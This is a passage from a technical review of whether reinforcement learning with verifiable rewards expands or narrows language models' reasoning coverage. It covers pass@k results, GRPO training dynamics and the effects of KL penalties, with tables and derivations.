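Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a winner-take-all effect. More simply, the model could also have learned a preference that was right for its training problems and applied it to problems where it was wrong. Any method that rewards the more accurate approach could produce this preference, even if it sampled both approaches equally often. The change also helped anyone who takes the first answer, because the larger model's single-attempt accuracy on Minerva more than doubled.

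### Which problems the model loses

Benchmark averages don't show whether the losses fall on hard problems. Yue and colleagues plotted how often Qwen2.5-7B solved each Minerva problem. After training, fewer problems had an accuracy of 10% or 20%, and more had an accuracy near 100% or exactly zero. So the model began to solve some of the problems it had rarely solved more often, and stopped solving others.

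Zhou sorted problems by difficulty in advance. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH with GRPO, in three runs with different random seeds, and drew 256 samples per test problem:

| Attempts k | Base model | After GRPO (mean of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% |

The fall at k = 256 is 0.8 points, about as large as the standard deviation between runs (0.7). On MATH500, coverage rose from 96.2% to 97.2%.

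Zhou sorted a separate set of 3,000 held-out problems into difficulty groups using samples from the base model, then measured coverage with new samples so that a lucky first test would not count as a later loss. The boundary group contains problems with a success probability between about 0.002 and 0.1. Above the lower limit, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is more than 40%. In this group, pass@256 fell by 39 points.

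A 39-point loss on a small group of problems barely changes the average, because each group counts only in proportion to its share of the benchmark. If 2% of the problems lose 39 points and the rest stay the same, the average falls by 0.78 points. A larger group could lose as much without lowering the average further if other problems gained enough to offset the loss. Those gains would have to come from problems with a success probability of 0.1 or less, because the base model already solves practically all the others within 256 attempts.

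However, Zhou's counts are inconsistent. On average, GRPO lost 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, but only 201 problems across all difficulty groups, a total that should include the boundary problems. Zhou doesn't explain the discrepancy. Losing 654 of 3,000 problems would also lower coverage by almost 22 percentage points unless hundreds of others became solvable, and Zhou reports hardly any new solutions to problems the base model couldn't solve.

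Zhou's benchmark scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, at both pass@1 and pass@256, on Omni-MATH and MATH500. But Zhou reports 1,000 updates with 256 problems each, while the matching GRPO scores from Yue and colleagues come from step 150 of a run with 128 problems per batch. Independent runs would be very unlikely to agree this closely, so Zhou's scores shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The concentration of losses among boundary problems is plausible but needs replication.

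Two of Zhou's control runs would be informative if they were replicated, but Zhou ran each only once. When training stopped at step 300, single-attempt accuracy was already as high as at step 1,000, but performance on boundary problems had fallen by 16 points instead of 39. When Zhou removed the training problems that the base model had failed in all eight samples, about 70% of the total, the drop shrank to 12 points. If easy problems did the damage by crowding out hard ones, removing the hard ones should have made the drop larger. But removing most of the data also changes how much the model trains, which could explain the smaller drop.

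Losses don't always fall on hard problems. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on single steps of invented algebra systems, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. Coverage rose, and the trained models solved an average of 22.6% of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, given eight attempts at each. Llama and Gemma got worse at some single steps, but only ones they had been good at before training, and they made large gains on those they had been bad at, which is the reverse of a winner-take-all pattern.

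### Do easy problems hold hard ones back?

The losses described so far were mostly on held-out problems. An earlier version of *POPE*, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, tracked the training problems. In a run it describes as typical, the share of problems that the model failed in all 16 rollouts fell and then rose. After step 150, these failed problems included some that the base model could solve. Over the same period, the number of problems that the model solved in all 16 rollouts kept growing. The timing fits interference from easier problems, but a single run without a comparison can't rule out other causes.

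Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 hard problems, with and without easy problems that it initially solved about 30% of the time. The model learned less on the hard problems when the easy ones were included. Because the researchers chose the mixture, the easy problems must have caused any difference beyond random variation between runs.

It is less clear how much of the difference comes from interference and how much from dilution, the loss of rollouts to the easy problems. Qu and colleagues list the same batch size and number of steps for all their runs. If the runs did use equal numbers of rollouts, each hard problem's share shrank as follows:

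| Training set | Rollouts per hard problem, relative to the first row | Gain in pass@1 (points) | Gain in pass@16 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard problems | 100% | 13.0 | 25.5 |
| Plus 256 easy | 50% | 7.7 | 16.4 |
| Plus 1,000 easy | 20% | 1.7 | 17.7 |

The gain in pass@1 falls roughly in line with the number of rollouts, so the shortage of rollouts could account for much of the effect. The gain in pass@16 doesn't follow that pattern, since it is slightly larger with 1,000 easy problems than with 256. Giving each hard problem the same number of rollouts in every run would show how much of the effect comes from the shortage.

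Other results show that the number of rollouts isn't the only factor. When the model also practised on versions of the hard problems that included the beginning of a solution, adding 1,000 easy problems reduced pass@1 on the original hard problems only from 15.50% to 13.98%. Fewer rollouts evidently do much less harm when successes are more common. Dilution also can't explain why an unrelated easy problem did more harm than a related one in the two-problem experiment, because both mixtures contained one easy and one hard problem. This is the cleanest evidence for interference, though the experiment was very small.

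Adding easy problems helped on AIME 2025, where pass@1 rose from 49.6% after training on hard problems alone to 57.2% with 256 easy problems and 61.9% with 1,000. Qu and colleagues attribute such gains to the easy problems being closer in difficulty to the benchmark. On HMMT 2025, a harder competition, adding 1,000 easy problems raised pass@1 from 31.0% to 37.0% but lowered pass@16 from 63.8% to 60.1%. The untrained model's pass@16 was 53.0%, so all the mixtures improved coverage at this fairly small k.

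The experiment also doesn't test whether the model loses boundary problems. Qu and colleagues chose hard problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, so it had almost no coverage of them to lose. Their results show that easy problems can slow the learning of new solutions. To find out whether easy problems also make a model lose solutions it already has, researchers would have to train with and without the easy problems and track problems that the base model solves perhaps once in a hundred attempts.

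## Does a fall in coverage mean that the model learned nothing new?

Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake trained ones at large k. This finding alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing, because that conclusion combines three different claims.

The first claim, that coverage fell, is about one benchmark, one way of sampling and one value of k. The second claim, that the model learned nothing new, doesn't follow from the first, because a benchmark average only shows the difference between gains and losses. A model that gains 40 problems and loses 150 gets the same score as one that gains none and loses 110. The third claim, that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base, covers every possible training run, so one good counterexample would refute it.

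### Updates that can't raise coverage

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that standard training would lower coverage even if the model were learning to solve new problems. They start from how much a small rise in p adds to pass@k on one problem:

d/dp [1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

With k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p is 256 at p = 0, about 20 at p = 0.01 and 0.0005 at p = 0.05. If one rollout in a group of eight is correct, the natural estimate of p is 1/8, and pass@256 is then within about 10^−15 of 1. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can't raise coverage. Chen and colleagues call this *overtraining*, meaning that the update no longer improves the metric but still concentrates probability on answers that were already likely.

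An estimate of p from eight rollouts is imprecise, though. A problem with p = 0.01 produces at least one success in 8% of groups, and its pass@256 is 0.92, which leaves some room for improvement. Chen and colleagues account for this uncertainty by averaging over all values of p, which they treat as equally likely before the rollouts. The expected benefit of raising p is then 8.73 for a problem with no successes and 0.27 for a problem with one. On a hard training set, where low values of p are more common than they assume, problems with one success would matter more.

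The argument explains why most updates don't raise coverage, but not why coverage falls, which still requires side effects through the shared parameters.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training went to problems it had nearly mastered. The table shows average scores on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems:

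| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 epochs raised single-attempt accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered coverage by 4.6 points, which is a good reason to stop early. But coverage had already fallen by 4.5 points in the first five epochs, while single-attempt accuracy was rising quickly, so training for too long explains only about half of the loss.

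### Problems gained and lost

Chen and colleagues also followed individual problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The base model failed all 256 attempts at 265 of them and solved the other 711 at least once. After 20 epochs of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 and no longer solved 152 of the 711.

Some of these changes are due to chance. If the model's success rate p on a problem stays the same and the two tests together produce c correct samples, the probability that they all fall in the second test is roughly 1/2^c. This probability is 50% for one correct sample and 3% for five. Chen and colleagues conclude that chance is an unlikely explanation for a gain with five or more correct samples. That is true of any single problem, but among hundreds of problems, a few such gains will happen by chance.

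Comparing gains with losses is a better test, because sampling an unchanged model twice would produce both equally often:

| Correct samples in the test where the model succeeded | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

The losses clearly exceed what chance would produce. The gains are less certain, and the three well-supported ones could easily be luck. Gains were more common early in training, with 70 at epoch 2, but again only three had five or more correct samples. The counts show that a falling average can hide gains, but they are weak evidence that the gains lasted.

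In another experiment, Chen and colleagues let only some training problems contribute to the updates. When they used only problems with no correct rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. When they instead used problems with one, four or eight correct rollouts, it fell, and it fell further as the number of correct rollouts increased. Because the researchers chose which problems to use, this experiment gives better evidence than the counts do that training on already solved problems causes the loss.

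It's less clear what the model learned from problems it never solved. GRPO would have skipped these groups, but Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and didn't subtract the group's mean, so every update in this run only penalised wrong answers. Penalising common mistakes spreads probability over other answers, some of which will be correct. Coverage may therefore have risen because the model's attempts became more varied, without it learning any new method. The experiment also used only one 7-billion-parameter model, with a single run per setting. Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, which gives most weight to problems with few or no successes.

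### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time.

*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures pass@k only up to k = 32. This reduces the influence of guessing but also hides most of what happens to boundary problems, because a problem with a success probability of 0.005 has a pass@32 of only 0.15.

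In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning. Their metric, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter language model judges each solution several times.

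The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k and in places overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every k up to 1,024. Much of the base model's apparent coverage there came from flawed solutions that happened to end in the right number, and a model loses nothing useful when it stops producing them.

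The result depends on the judge, which could reject a base model's solution because it is terse or messy. Wen and colleagues read some of the rejected solutions themselves and agreed that they contained serious errors. Yue and colleagues had earlier read AIME solutions and judged the base model more favourably, but they checked only six problems and used a different pair of models.

The advantage was smaller on MATH500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the model having trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, whereas Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers.

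Wen and colleagues also tested coding, where guessing matters much less. They found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B had higher pass@k than its starting model at up to 1,024 attempts on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse with other models. Lucky answers can't explain this disagreement, but the starting models might, because AceReason's had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

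*INFUSER* (2026) reports mixed results even when multiple-choice tests are left out. Its trained version of Qwen3-8B-Base stayed above the base model on four mathematics benchmarks at every k up to 128, but on BBEH, a test of general reasoning, the two curves crossed at k = 4.

### Sampling settings

Pass@k also depends on the temperature. Yue and colleagues used 0.6 because the base model got worse above 1.0, while changing the temperature had little effect on the trained model. A higher temperature can restore some of the trained model's lost variety, but *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) found that it also lowers single-attempt accuracy.

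Zhou and Li measured this trade-off on the Countdown puzzle by trying 20 combinations of sampling settings on their final PPO checkpoint. The best combination found 19.4% of the distinct solutions, compared with 33.7% for the checkpoint at step 50, and it lowered pass@1 to 0.238. Changing the sampling settings therefore couldn't restore most of the lost solutions.

Sampling at a single temperature can also underestimate the base model. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version trained with reinforcement learning, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. At a fixed temperature, Qwen3-4B solved fewer problems than Polaris, no matter how many samples were drawn. When the researchers pooled its samples from several temperatures, it solved 27 problems, as many as Polaris. The comparison favours Qwen3-4B, since Polaris used only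 one temperature, but it shows that a model can fail a problem hundreds of times at one temperature and still be able to solve it.

The limit on answer length also affects scores. A model that runs out of tokens before stating its answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning was correct up to that point. Training may teach it to finish within the limit, which raises its score without teaching it any new mathematics.

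### Mostly more reliable

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separates these effects. The study compares 20 publicly released models, trained with reinforcement learning, with the models they started from. The starting models could already write long chains of reasoning. Yang drew eight answers per problem and split each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- *Finishing*: the model states an answer before it runs out of tokens.
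- *Reliability*: the answers it finishes are correct more often.
- *Reach*: the trained model solves problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. Yang subtracts the cases where the reverse happened.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Sixteen of the models were trained with a limit long enough for the starting model to finish nearly all its answers. On physics problems at that limit, these models gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. Reach did not exceed 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets.

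Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, taking further samples for 121 of them. The starting model solved 87 of these within 56 more attempts. On another 22, the two models' results no longer differed when both answered again. On nine more, the starting model's answer was right but in a form that the checker rejected. This left three problems that only the trained model had solved. Yang read the other 23 without resampling and found two more, for a total of five out of 144.

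This is good evidence that reach is rare, but the definition excludes any problem on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once in eight attempts. Including these problems would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, a model with an unusually long training run, but most of the other models would stay at or below 2 points. The definition also counts a problem as already within the starting model's ability if that model solves it once in 60 attempts, even if the trained model solves it every time.

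Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that produce the gain in pass@1. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a GRPO-trained version of it, and 120 AIME problems. They built a hybrid that sampled from the base model except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and there it used the trained model's token. This affected only about 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the gain.

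Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was alone enough to recover 35% of the gain. But a sampling method that strengthens the base model's existing preferences brought no consistent improvement on AIME, so training had not simply sharpened the whole distribution.

A larger test of the same models gave these results:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
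|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's choices are evidently more useful than its own coverage suggests, because they help solve additional problems when the rest of the text stays varied. The hybrid solved about six points more than the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). The base and trained models tie at 256 attempts, which on its own suggests that training only improved reliability. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the hybrid's result proves new reasoning ability. The hybrid runs both models at every step, and its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

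### Cases where the trained model stays ahead

ProRL, introduced in 2025, is the best-known case for long training. It runs reinforcement learning for much longer than most experiments and periodically resets the reference model in its KL penalty. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), ProRL's developers argue that such training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. Wen and colleagues add that the developers suspect earlier experiments trained on too few subjects and stopped too soon.

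*The Invisible Leash* (2025) tested ProRL on puzzles, including graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. On three versions, the base model solved 10% to 14% of the puzzles in one attempt and needed between 64 and 2,048 attempts to solve all of them. ProRL solved at least 96% in one attempt. On a version with 20 points, the base model solved none in one or two attempts, while ProRL solved 88% in one and 98% in two. Two attempts are too few to show that the base model would never succeed, but the improvement is very large. The study also lists tasks on which ProRL's coverage shrank.

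Yang's results for ProRL v2 are less impressive. The model was trained for 3,000 steps on data that included science problems, but by Yang's main measure, its whole gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing within that limit. It did account for two of the five physics problems that held up, though. Across 16 models, longer training was barely associated with more reach.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer case in *AUXSPEC*. They trained models to use the proof language Lean to write formal specifications, which define exactly what counts as a correct output of a program. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 19,492 examples, then applied reinforcement learning, which raised pass@1 on 300 test problems from 18.7% to 65.7%.

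The trained model stayed ahead of the fine-tuned one at every k. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7%:

| Solved within 256 attempts | Problems |
|---|---|
| By both models | 256 |
| Only after reinforcement learning | 33 |
| Only before reinforcement learning | 1 |
| By neither | 10 |

A ratio of 33 to 1 is far too lopsided to be sampling noise. With only eight attempts, the trained model solved more problems (88.2%) than the fine-tuned model did with 256. The fine-tuned model was still improving, but the last doubling of its attempts added only 2.7 points.

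Unlike ordinary RLVR, this training gave the model partial rewards for progress, such as writing a specification that compiled but failed a test. For specification writing, no rollout fully succeeded in 37% of the groups, but the partial rewards still gave a signal in 87.9% of them. Partial rewards remove the main obstacle that on-policy sampling creates for hard problems, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary right-or-wrong reward would have done as well.

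The comparison also starts from the fine-tuned model, not the original Qwen model. Some of the new solutions may reflect better command of Lean, since far fewer attempts failed to compile by the end of training. Language models helped decide which specifications to accept. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90.

### When is an ability new?

Zhou comes close to claiming that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model, writing that without outside exploration RLVR can only use, preserve or destroy what the base distribution already contains. Whether this is true depends on what "contains" means. A language model gives every text some probability, however small, so in the strictest sense the base model already contains every proof. If "contains" means "is likely to produce in 256 attempts", the claim can be tested by experiment, and *AUXSPEC*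 is evidence against it if the fine-tuned model counts as the base.

The solutions a model is likely to produce also change during training. Practice on easier problems can enable it to solve harder ones, as in Zelikman and colleagues' addition task.

Training that only makes a model more reliable at steps it could already do can still let it solve problems it almost never solved before. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model completes the task 82% of the time. The gains on multi-step problems in the algebra experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this pattern.

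Making each step more reliable adds little once every step is nearly certain, and it doesn't help with a problem that needs an idea the model never tries. The model must also be able to practise the steps separately or in shorter combinations, because a model that succeeds at the full task once in a million attempts would almost never earn a reward on it.

### Small models and recent proofs

Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and often from runs of a few hundred steps. Yang found somewhat more reach in most of the models with 7 billion or more parameters than in any smaller one, but part of the difference came from the form of their answers. The 32-billion-parameter model's reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4 when a more lenient judge graded its answers. It is therefore unclear whether larger models gain more new abilities from reinforcement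 learning.

The strongest models of late 2026 can clearly do far more than these experiments test. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, although credit for the method is disputed. In November, an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about paths along the edges of high-dimensional polyhedra (Gil Kalai, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, 2026).

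These proofs show that current training methods, taken together, can produce new mathematics. They don't show how much of that ability comes from reinforcement learning, because the results also depend on pretraining, the amount of computation and, for Navier–Stokes, a search by thousands of agents. To measure reinforcement learning's contribution, a laboratory would have to test the model from before that training on the same problems, with the same tools and number of attempts.

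## What does a KL penalty toward the base model change?

Most of the controlled runs that lost coverage had no KL penalty, so adding one is an obvious remedy. In theory, a model trained perfectly under the penalty would solve every problem at least as often as the base model does. Real training is far from perfect, and in the few experiments that tested a penalty, it reduced or stopped the loss of coverage but also limited improvement.

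### The best distribution under the penalty

Take a single problem and write π₀(y) for the base model's probability of answer y. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the reverse KL:

J = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The best distribution multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. To check that π* is optimal, take logarithms, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z, and substitute this for r(y) in J:

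J = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference in *Lecture 10*.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the probability of each correct answer is multiplied by exp(1/β) before the rescaling, and the probability of each wrong answer stays the same. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of exp(1/β) on every problem, whatever its difficulty. At β = 0.2 that factor is e⁵, or about 148.

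| Base success probability | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.2 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.94 | above 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |

The success rate doesn't fall on any of these problems. At β = 0.2, if the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the trained model solves it about once in eight, and pass@256 rises from 0.23 to nearly 1. A model that reached this optimum would have higher pass@k than the base model at every k, so their curves could not cross.

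Since the probabilities of all correct answers are multiplied by the same factor, they keep the proportions they had in the base model. The earlier example had a common correct solution (probability 0.6), a rare correct one (0.1) and a wrong answer (0.3). At β = 0.2, their probabilities at the optimum are 0.855, 0.142 and 0.003. The common solution is still 6 times as likely as the rare one, whereas plain policy gradient without a penalty had made it 103 times as likely by the time the model succeeded in 99.9% of attempts.

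*SAGE* (2026) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same formula, arguing that reverse KL confines exploration to what the base model already produces and neglects rare correct answers. The formula rules out only answers with a base probability of exactly zero, and a language model gives every text some probability. If a solution has a base probability of 10⁻²⁰, then at β = 0.02 its odds grow by a factor of e⁵⁰, and the optimum gives it a probability of 0.98. Training would fail to find this solution because the model would never sample it in practice, not because of the objective. *SAGE* is right, though, that the optimum never favours a rare correct answer over a common one.

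### Why hard problems cost more

Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability p, and training eliminates its wrong answers while keeping its correct answers in the same proportions. Each correct answer's probability then rises by a factor of 1/p, so the KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/p), the smallest possible for a model that always answers correctly. This is 0.7 nats at p = 0.5 and 6.9 nats at p = 0.001. The gain in expected reward is 1 − p, which can't exceed 1.

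| Base success probability | KL cost of always being right | KL cost of never being right | β below which always being right beats staying at the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.14 |

At β = 0.2, perfect accuracy on the hardest of these problems would incur a penalty of 0.2 × 6.9 = 1.38 for a gain of about 1 in reward. The optimum therefore stops at a success probability of 0.13, and the penalty restrains improvement most on the problems where the model has the most to learn.

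The third column gives the penalty for the opposite change, in which the model drops all its correct answers. That penalty is ln(1/(1 − p)), which is close to p when p is small. On the hardest problem, it is about 7,000 times smaller than the penalty for mastering the problem. A perfectly trained model wouldn't drop its correct answers, because it would also lose reward. But if updates for other problems make the rare solution less likely, the penalty on this problem barely opposes them. The penalty protects the rare solution mostly by limiting how far the updates for easier problems can move the model.

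### The fixed point of GRPO

GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation, which changes the optimum. Mroueh analyses an idealised version in which each round finds the exact optimum given the previous round's statistics:

new odds = base odds × exp(1/(β · s))

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards under the previous model, with a tiny constant added to the variance. Since s is at most about 0.5, the factor is at least about exp(2/β). At β = 0.2 that is 22,000 instead of 148, and a problem that starts at 0.001 reaches at least 0.96 instead of 0.13. The same β therefore restrains GRPO much less than it restrains plain policy gradient.

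A *fixed point* is a success probability that another round would leave unchanged. Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above the base model's success probability, for any positive β and any problem that the base model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. This holds because the exponential factor is always greater than 1, so the new odds exceed the base odds.

The same argument applies when the success probability never converges. Mroueh found no convergence with β = 5 and a base probability of 0.001. The formula gives success probabilities of about 0.35, 0.0015 and 0.14 in the first three rounds. They swing because a low success probability makes s small and the next factor huge, while a moderate one makes s larger and the next factor smaller. Every value still stays above the base probability of 0.001.

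The theorem assumes that the model can represent any distribution, that each round finds the exact optimum, and that the algorithm doesn't cap probability ratios. Mroueh also shows that small accumulated errors leave the success probability close to the fixed point, but the errors in a real run may not be small. When Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with β = 0.1, average success on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. At that β, the theory predicts near-certain success on any question the base model solves even 1% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from questions the base model never solved, whose success rates hardly moved. Mroueh attributes the remaining distance from the fixed points to computational and statistical errors.

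If the exact optimum raises success on every problem the base model sometimes solves, the losses in real runs must have another cause. The possible causes are finite samples, parameters shared between problems, and incomplete optimisation. Zhou's argument for finite samples starts from the formula for plain rewards, where β is the inverse of the penalty weight used here. But that formula treats each problem separately. A model whose shared parameters can't match all the targets at once may do best overall by giving up some success on a few problems.

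### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a lack of variety can be the correct solution to the penalised objective, and not a failure to reach it. They compare two answers under the optimum:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

A small β turns slight differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative with the same probability under the base model. In RLVR this is harmless when it favours right answers over wrong ones, but it can also favour some correct answers over others if the reward includes extras such as a length penalty. If a longer correct solution earns 0.01 less than a shorter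 one, its relative probability falls by a factor of 22,000 at β = 0.001, but only by a factor of 1.3 at β = 0.04.

When two solutions have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the optimum keeps the base model's preference between them, whatever the value of β. If one is a thousand times as likely as the other under the base model, it is also a thousand times as likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse, because they call a distribution diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability. The optimum is often narrow in that sense, but among correct answers it is no narrower than the base model, so it can't explain why training loses solutions the base model had.

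In their own experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 in a set format, with a reward of 1 for both. Of the ordinary runs, which used β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model preferred. In theory, 1 and 2 keep their base proportions at the optimum, so any run that settled on 2 did not reach it. Runs that dropped 2 completely didn't reach it either, unless the base model hardly ever wrote 2. The drift toward whichever answer is ahead explains these runs better than the target distribution does.

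A small β can be too weak to stop that drift. In the three-output example, training without a penalty eventually raises the success probability to 0.99 and the ratio between the correct solutions to 33. At that point the reward still widens the gap between their logits at a rate of 0.0093, while a penalty would narrow it at a rate of about 0.13β, so the two effects balance at β ≈ 0.07. At β = 0.001 the reward's effect is about 70 times as strong as the penalty's, so the proportions would recover only very late, once the model almost never failed. This supports the view of Sinha and colleagues that the penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning, although the exact optimum keeps the base model's proportions at any positive β.

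GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target. Their method, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), picks the good answer in a batch with the highest probability under the base model. Every other good answer gets a bonus of β times the gap between its base log-probability and that of the picked answer. In the three-output example at β = 0.2, the rare solution would earn an extra 0.2 × ln 6 ≈ 0.36, and both correct solutions would end with a probability of about 0.5. Many of the MARA runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often, with nearly full reward. The improvement was smaller in a drug-design task, where the number of distinct high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834.

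The bonus applies only to answers the model has sampled, so it doesn't help with a problem the model never solves. In long mathematical solutions, much of the difference in log-probability may come from length and wording, so the bonus could favour odd phrasing over a different method.

### Solutions that no longer appear in the samples

The penalty averages over the trained model's own samples, which limits what it can bring back. Let z be the logit of the success probability and z₀ its value in the base model. If right and wrong answers each keep their base proportions, exact gradient ascent on the penalised objective moves z at a rate of

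p(1 − p) · [1 − β(z − z₀)]

The bracket is zero at z = z₀ + 1/β, the optimum derived above. If the success probability has fallen below the base model's, the bracket is greater than 1 and the penalty adds to the reward's upward push. But p(1 − p) multiplies both effects, and this factor is nearly zero when correct answers have become very rare.

Suppose updates for other problems have reduced one problem's success probability from 0.02 to 0.0001. With β = 0.2, the bracket is 2.06, so the penalty roughly doubles the upward push. The push is still only 0.0002, about 95 times weaker than when the success probability was 0.02.

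That figure is an average over all possible samples. A group of eight rollouts has a 0.08% chance of containing a correct one, and without one the reward gives no signal. The wrong rollouts also give almost no signal through the penalty, because the model now writes wrong answers only 1.02 times as often as the base model did. A penalty averaged over the base model's samples would keep including the lost solutions.

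Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, describe the same weakness in a model with two modes, an old one to keep and a new one to learn. When the averages are computed exactly, minimising the reverse KL to a target that contains both modes preserves the old one. But once the old mode is rare, a batch of the model's own samples may contain none of it, and the update then resembles training on the new mode alone. They call this *old-mode starvation* and prevent it by mixing saved samples of the old mode into each batch.

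Zhou likewise sees the penalty as a way to limit early drift, not to recover what the model has lost. Even this effect builds gradually from zero, because the KL divergence is at its minimum and has zero gradient while the model is still identical to the base model. In the earlier two-problem example of ray interference, performance on the harder problem would therefore start to decline just as fast with a penalty as without one.

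### What the software penalises

Computing the exact divergence between two models would require summing over every possible answer, so training software estimates it token by token from the rollouts. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares two common formulas for this estimate. K1 is the log-ratio, ln(trained probability / base probability). K3 is ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ is the base probability divided by the trained one. K3 usually varies less between samples.

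Both formulas estimate the same divergence correctly on average. Their gradients differ, however, and also depend on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly:

| Formula and position | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in some runs |
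| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

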